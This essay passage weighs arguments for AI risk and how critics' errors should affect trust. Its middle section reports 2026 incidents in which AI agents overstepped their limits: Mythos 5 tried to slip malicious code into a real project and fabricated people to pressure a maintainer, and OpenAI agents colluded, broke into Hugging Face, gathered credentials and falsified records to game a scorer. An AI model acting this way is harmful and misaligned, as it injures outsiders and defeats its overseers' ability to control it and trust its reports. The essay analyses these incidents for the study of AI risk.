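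Another test is whether anyone had stated the new argument before the old one failed. The boat race came before Shah's criticism of the coherence argument, so nobody devised the concern about measured success to replace that argument. Salib and Goldstein published their essay after language models had made the old picture look doubtful. The timing doesn't count against their argument, but it means other people have to check it more carefully.

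Later arguments for AI risk need extra care because clever people can find a plausible argument for almost anything. Suppose people who want to keep believing AI is dangerous would come up with a plausible new argument 95% of the time if it is dangerous and 90% of the time if it isn't. If you thought there was a 20% chance of danger, learning that they had produced one should move you only to about 21%. To move you further, the argument needs support you can examine for yourself. In 2020, Garfinkel thought such support was mostly missing.

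A person's stated confidence provides another check. Suppose the imaginary person whose estimate for the maximizer story fell from 29% to 9% also thinks reward hacking creates a separate 15% chance of disaster. If the two routes are independent, the total is now 1 − 0.91 × 0.85, or about 23%. If the person discovered the reward hacking argument only after the maximizer estimate fell, their total estimate should have dropped to 9% before rising to 23%. If they believed both arguments all along, it should have started at about 40%. A total estimate that stayed at 29% throughout is inconsistent with both histories.

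People seldom write such numbers down at each stage, but some have visibly changed their views. Garfinkel and Ngo both lost confidence in the early arguments. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents reduce one kind of AI risk, and Goldstein later wrote with Salib about a different kind.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Both sides could test the newer arguments against two serious incidents from July 2026. One happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had asked several models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. To see what the models could do, the testers had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters.

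According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI listed. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Anthropic's own model.

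Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

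With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. If its true rate were below 88%, a result like that would happen less than 5% of the time. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Five of the six other models tested also often continued in situations where, if asked, they said that continuing would cause harm. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 replays.

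This confirms the doubt about Thorstad's cancer example, since a model can condemn an action when asked and still take it during a task. The replays also fit poorly with the idea that AI failures will mostly be erratic, because the model did the same wrong thing every time.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in something like motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In some answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. Skeptics accuse AI critics of the same thing, choosing the conclusion first and finding the reasons afterwards.

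The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task. They call their evidence indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the incident supports a version of the argument about measured success that few people had spelled out, in which training distorts a model's conclusions as well as its actions. The incident gives less support to the early fear of machines with strange goals, because Mythos 5 was pursuing the goal its testers had given it.

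They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an uninvolved party in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for the older Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. This is roughly the trend that the reward hacking argument predicts. However, Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated, so its behavior may be weaker evidence of what it would do outside a simulation. The rate also fell to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5, both of which came after Mythos 5.

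### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Earlier that month, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of difficult security tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the break-in at Hugging Face.

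The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks. They believed an automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answers by the intended method, and they wanted information that would help them fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Nobody had reported reward hacking on this scale before, and the details closely match the argument. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An honest attempt at one of them would have earned nothing. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common while it was training a model that contributed to the one mainly responsible, and that the training had reinforced the cheating.

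The reward hacking argument does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is odd for a system trained to raise its own score. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. This explanation was made after the fact, but it could be tested, because models without such training should be less inclined to cooperate.

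Some agents also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This resembles what Omohundro and Bostrom expected of a maximizer, but these agents were hardly efficient, since they interfered with each other's work and spent days trying to get around a check that did not exist. Turner's account, in which seeking access can be a habit, fits them better. Other agents refused to take part, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical".

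Garfinkel's prediction about gradual progress came true, since a serious failure appeared while the systems were still far too weak to take over the world. The agents weren't waiting until they were strong enough to act, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. They did falsify parts of their own records in about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined, but in the cases the investigators saw, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

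Garfinkel had also thought that people would be less likely to be caught off guard if problems showed up early. That was only partly true at OpenAI. In late May, a team there noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that behavior was.

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that before seeing the evidence, she had been wrong about five things, including the scale of the attack and the agents' motives. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She worries that agents could establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, and that later models could protect and extend it until the company depended on them. One reader wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description,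 since the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete a task.

### What skeptics say the incidents do not show

The simplest objection is that the testers created the conditions for the behavior. The programmer Simon Willison called the behavior in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising", because AISI had left internet access on and turned the safety filters off. AISI partly agrees. It acknowledges that its design choices contributed, that a misconfigured prompt in some runs made the task seem impossible within the rules, and that nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. It also can't say how likely such behavior is in other settings.

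OpenAI's tests also support the objection. After the incident, it found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in the ordinary ChatGPT product. If a model breaks in during 20% of test runs, a hundredfold drop would leave one run in 500. That is a big improvement, but it would still be a problem for a company running millions of agents.

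Willison's objection explains why the models could reach outsiders, but not why Mythos 5 kept going after learning that the target was a real person. The 22 replays that stopped after an explicit ban suggest that clearer instructions would have prevented most of the harm. That matters to a company running security tests, but a model that obeys only explicit bans would need a list of every harmful act, which developers can't write in advance.

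A second objection is that people have treated several different failures as one trend. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, that earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident, and that AISI had allowed access on purpose. He thought their common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. If so, the incidents are partly evidence of carelessness, which companies can fix faster than they can change how models learn.

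There is also some evidence that serious cases are rare. Anthropic searched its records for other cases of unintended internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. The search found the four known incidents, all in security tests built by the same outside partner, and no others as bad or worse. It covered only certain records and relied on one of Anthropic's own models as the reviewer, but the result doesn't suggest that models attack outsiders whenever they get the chance.

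Skeptics can also accept everything the investigators reported and still doubt that it leads to catastrophe. Thorstad criticized the power premise in June, a month before the incidents, but his distinction still applies, because seeking access to pass a test falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how the behavior arose in training. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, including a model that had taken part in the attack.

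Someone who already thought reward hacking was dangerous should therefore be more confident that training can produce it and that capable models can take it to extremes. The incidents provide much less evidence about whether people will fail to correct it, and Christiano's argument depends most on that step.

The low attack rates for Anthropic's newer models could be evidence that companies can correct the problem. But Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models behave better or are better at recognizing tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. If the low rates hold up in work that models have no reason to think is a test, developers are fixing problems as they appear, as Barnett and colleagues expected. If the attacks return in that work, the improved test results will have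 been misleading, and Christiano's warning about systems that score well while developers are watching will look much stronger.

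## What a mistake reveals about the critic's reliability

Most people can't trace a projection back to its sources or rerun a climate model with a mistake fixed. When they hear that a critic got something wrong, they reasonably wonder what else the critic got wrong. A mistake that hardly affects the argument can still matter to them, because they were relying on the critic's judgment.

### Choosing between experts

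Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't know whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice may be able to check it, now or later. Most premises in a technical argument are esoteric, and a novice will also struggle to judge how well they support the conclusion.

Facts about the speaker are often easier to find. Suppose you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions. Then you open your eyes and see that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. The descriptions may have been right, but you no longer have a reason to think so.

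Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to judge between experts: how they argue, how many other experts agree with each, how others rate their expertise, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more, even if the novice can't assess the answers. But quick, smooth answers may only show that someone is a practiced debater. Pinker declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate, similarly saying it would reward "zingers and gotchas".

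Counting experts can mislead too. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right. The same is true of people who repeat a rumor they all got from one source.

Track records have an advantage as evidence of reliability because some claims that only experts can check at first can later be checked by anyone. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can look up on the day to see whether it happens. A small mistake in a warning can be useful in the same way, since it may be the only part of the warning that a novice can check. The best case for caring about incidental errors is that they are a sample of the critic's work, and a novice has few other samples.

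### What one mistake does to trust

Suppose you think a critic is 70% likely to be reliable, and that reliable critics make a certain kind of mistake in 20% of their warnings while unreliable ones make it in 60%. You then learn that this critic's warning contains that mistake. Out of 100 such critics, 70 are reliable and 14 of those make the mistake, while 30 are unreliable and 18 of those make it. So 14 of the 32 critics who make the mistake are reliable, and your estimate that this critic is reliable should fall from 70% to about 44%.

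If you had checked and found no mistake, your estimate of the probability that the critic is reliable should have risen to about 82%, since 56 of the 68 critics who avoid the mistake are reliable. Someone who lowers their trust after every mistake but never raises it after a clean check will eventually distrust everyone.

How much a mistake should lower your trust in an author depends on how many of the author's claims you checked. Suppose a reliable author gets 1% of claims wrong and an unreliable one gets 5% wrong, and each writes a report with 300 claims. The reliable author has about a 95% chance of making at least one mistake, and the unreliable author is almost certain to. If you were 70% confident that the author was reliable, learning that the report contains a mistake should lower your confidence only to about 69%. The IPCC's wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers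 appeared in a report with thousands of claims, so that error is weak evidence about the rest. Finding 15 errors in the 300 claims would be strong evidence that the author is unreliable.

How a mistake comes to light also affects how much to trust the critic. Molina and Rowland discovered their own error in ignoring chlorine nitrate, and they published the finding although it weakened their warning. Careless or dishonest critics seldom do that, so this mistake was, if anything, a reason to trust Molina and Rowland more. Wakefield's errors nearly all favored the claim that the vaccine was harmful, and he had an undisclosed reason to favor that claim, so the errors pointed to bias and not just carelessness.

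### What the lower figure applies to

When you trust a critic less, you should also be less confident in whatever you believe on the critic's word. Suppose an engineer tells you that a factory's safety valve failed a private test, and you think a reliable engineer would be right about this 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. If you think this engineer is 70% likely to be reliable, you should be 78% sure that the valve failed. If a mistake then lowers that chance to 44%, you should be about 68% sure. The drop is smaller than many people would expect because unreliable people are often right.

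If the engineer also gives you a published inspection record that shows the valve leaking, the mistake doesn't make that record less reliable. You can read it yourself, and even if the engineer habitually lied, the record would show the same thing. The engineer may have picked the one record in fifty that shows a leak, though, so it's still worth checking the others.

A critic's reliability matters most when the evidence is private. An outsider could check the mistaken average in the hockey-stick paper by redoing the calculation. Nobody outside Anthropic and its evaluators can check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so readers have to rely on the two organizations' reputations. A small mistake by either would matter more to readers than the same mistake in a paper with public data.

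### Mistakes in a different skill

To count against the conclusion, the mistake also has to involve a skill that the conclusion depends on. Aaronson published a 2022 exchange with Pinker in which he imagined an AI that thinks like Einstein but a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, and that in the early 1950s Einstein had offered world government as the only way to prevent humanity's destruction. Pinker was arguing that intelligence is not one general power. If he is right, that is also a reason not to treat reliability as one general trait, since nobody should doubt relativity because of Einstein's politics.

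In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has admitted he was wrong. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) uses the admission against AI "doomerism". The mistake is a good reason to discount Hinton's predictions about how quickly AI will replace a profession. That speed depends on hospitals, patients and regulators as well as on software. The mistake is a much weaker reason to discount his view that people may lose control of very capable systems, although he could be too hasty about both.

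Even a mistake that gives you good reason to doubt a critic can lead you to dismiss someone who turns out to be right. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson writes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was one of the few people who predicted the recent advances in AI. But Kurzweil also confidently forecast other things, such as a "Singularity" around 2045, and Aaronson thought these forecasts were so absurdly precise that no sound method could have produced them. Aaronson says that even with hindsight, he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened, so it may have been reasonable to discount Kurzweil's forecasts.

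Some things people say about critics don't bear on their reliability. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or passing on, that people fear AI because they are men and that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy. Pinker denied making personal attacks and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Whatever Pinker said, such remarks would be evidence of unreliability only if men, or people with unconventional lives, made more mistakes about AI than others who had studied it as much.

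### Scoring the correctors

People who correct a critic also make claims that can be checked. In his October 2026 letter, Alexander compared Pinker's forecasts about AI with what had happened. He started in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, and said that Pinker had found further progress implausible at every stage since.

The psychologist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could fail when asked how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. In 2022 Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". GPT-4 could answer the question correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that a chatbot could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". It has done so by one common measure,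 the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete half the time. Williams reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

Pinker's 2022 forecast was more careful than the list suggests. He said "perhaps", admitted that such networks had already refuted his intuitions, and argued that even a model without the blunders would not be approaching general intelligence. Still, he was wrong several times in the same direction, on a subject where he was correcting others. The misses all seem to come from one belief, that larger models would not overcome the weaknesses of smaller ones, so they count for less than several unrelated mistakes would. They are a reason to give little weight to Pinker's word about what AI won't be able to do, but they are not evidence about his separate claim that an intelligent tool need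 not want to dominate anyone, because none of the forecasts tested it.

In November Pinker applied the same test to Alexander. When it was published, *AI 2027* called 2027 the most likely year, and Pinker observed that 2027 was about six weeks away. But in the scenario, the AI system becomes extremely powerful in 2027 and kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. A forecaster can also call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a 20% chance, if every other year gets less. Pinker noted that the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later. If 2027 passes without such a system, that will count only slightly against them.

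*AI 2027* has predicted the pace of AI well so far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd, who writes about careers and AI, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. A novice who followed Goldman's advice to consider people's interests would have distrusted the company leaders, who profit when others expect fast progress. But the leaders' forecasts were more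 accurate than those of the superforecasters, whom the novice had good reason to trust.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026 AI produced a computer-checked proof for one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

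"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to one survey were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The one large miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Progress also sped up during Todd's period, which favored people who habitually expect a lot. Hinton's forecast about radiologists would have scored badly over the five years it covered.

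### What a forecasting record can't settle

The 2022 tournament was partly meant to find out whether accurate forecasters hold different views about distant risks. The superforecasters gave a much lower chance of extinction from AI than the experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. One concerned the gold-medal score that AI achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

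Both groups thought it unlikely, but the experts gave it almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If you had initially thought the two groups equally likely to understand AI progress better, this result alone would make you about 79% confident that the experts did. The experts also did better on three other questions about AI benchmarks. Across all four questions, the superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%.

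Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about clean energy. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. As individuals, neither superforecasters nor experts beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue.

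The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on these questions and how much long-term risk they saw. So you can't use a good record so far to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to believe. This may change, since most of the questions are still open and the next group comes due in 2030.

The missed gold medal could still affect the superforecasters' low estimate more directly. If one of them gave AI a tiny chance of causing extinction by 2100 because they expected it to stay weak for decades, they have lost a reason for the estimate and should raise it. The same would be true of a forecaster who had been right about everything else.

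### Marcus on Coxon

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity this decade. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the prediction of extinction but begins by defending Coxon against false attacks. People had lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, called him a Democratic operative without real evidence, and described him as an entry-level employee, although he had spent over two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

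Marcus then says that some of Coxon's claims are true and some speculative, and that Coxon is in a position to know only some of them. Coxon spent about three years at the two companies, so he can report what people there commonly think. Marcus believes him about this, and finds support in a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Marcus sees less reason to think that people at these companies understand how the world works outside their technical field. He argues that extinction would involve something like a war between people and machines, and says he has never seen anyone on Coxon's side explain convincingly how the machines would kill everyone.

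This is a good way to treat a witness. By the same reasoning, Hubinger's agreement is strong evidence that people at Anthropic hold this belief, since he is one of them. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because colleagues who have talked to each other for years may be more like Goldman's guru and followers than like independent experts.

Marcus is less careful when he turns from Coxon to "Doomers" as a group and writes that they seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works". He could have pointed out the missing explanation without judging them all. He also complains that their warnings have made AI companies richer and more powerful. That could be a reason to stop giving them, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are false.

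Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the recent breakthroughs in mathematics, and Todd notes that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy" in July 2025. Readers who rely on Marcus's judgment of AI should remember that mistake when he says that machines won't try to take over the world anytime soon. But his question about how a war would be won doesn't depend on his judgment, and Coxon's side still needs to answer it.

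### Publicizing a single error

Marcus carefully separated Coxon's claims, but people with a stake in an argument often use one mistake against everything connected with it. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how this happened to the research on nuclear winter. Sagan's team had overestimated the cooling, and by 1986 other scientists had published lower estimates from better models. That year Russell Seitz attacked the research in *The National Interest*, a foreign-policy magazine. He treated the lower estimates as a sign that the warning had been political all along, and made the same charge against scientists and scientific institutions in general.

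The error was real, and Sagan had made himself easier to criticize by publishing the warning in a popular magazine before the scientific paper came out. A reader could fairly have trusted him a little less afterwards. But the scientists who found the error also studied nuclear winter, and their own results still showed summer temperatures over land falling by about 12°C. In Oreskes and Conway's account, the field had worked as science should.

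When opponents of a field publicize only its most embarrassing error, readers learn almost nothing about how careful the field is. Suppose the opponents check 1,000 of the field's claims, find ten errors and put the most embarrassing one on the front page. If the field had made 50 errors, the front page would look much the same. Readers need to know how many claims somebody checked and how many of them held up.

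Seitz's reasoning also penalizes critics who correct themselves. If a published correction damages a whole field's reputation, critics have a reason to keep quiet about their own mistakes. Rowland and Molina's work on chlorine nitrate delayed an official report by months and gave the manufacturers a better argument. They would have looked more reliable by Seitz's reasoning if they had told no one about it.
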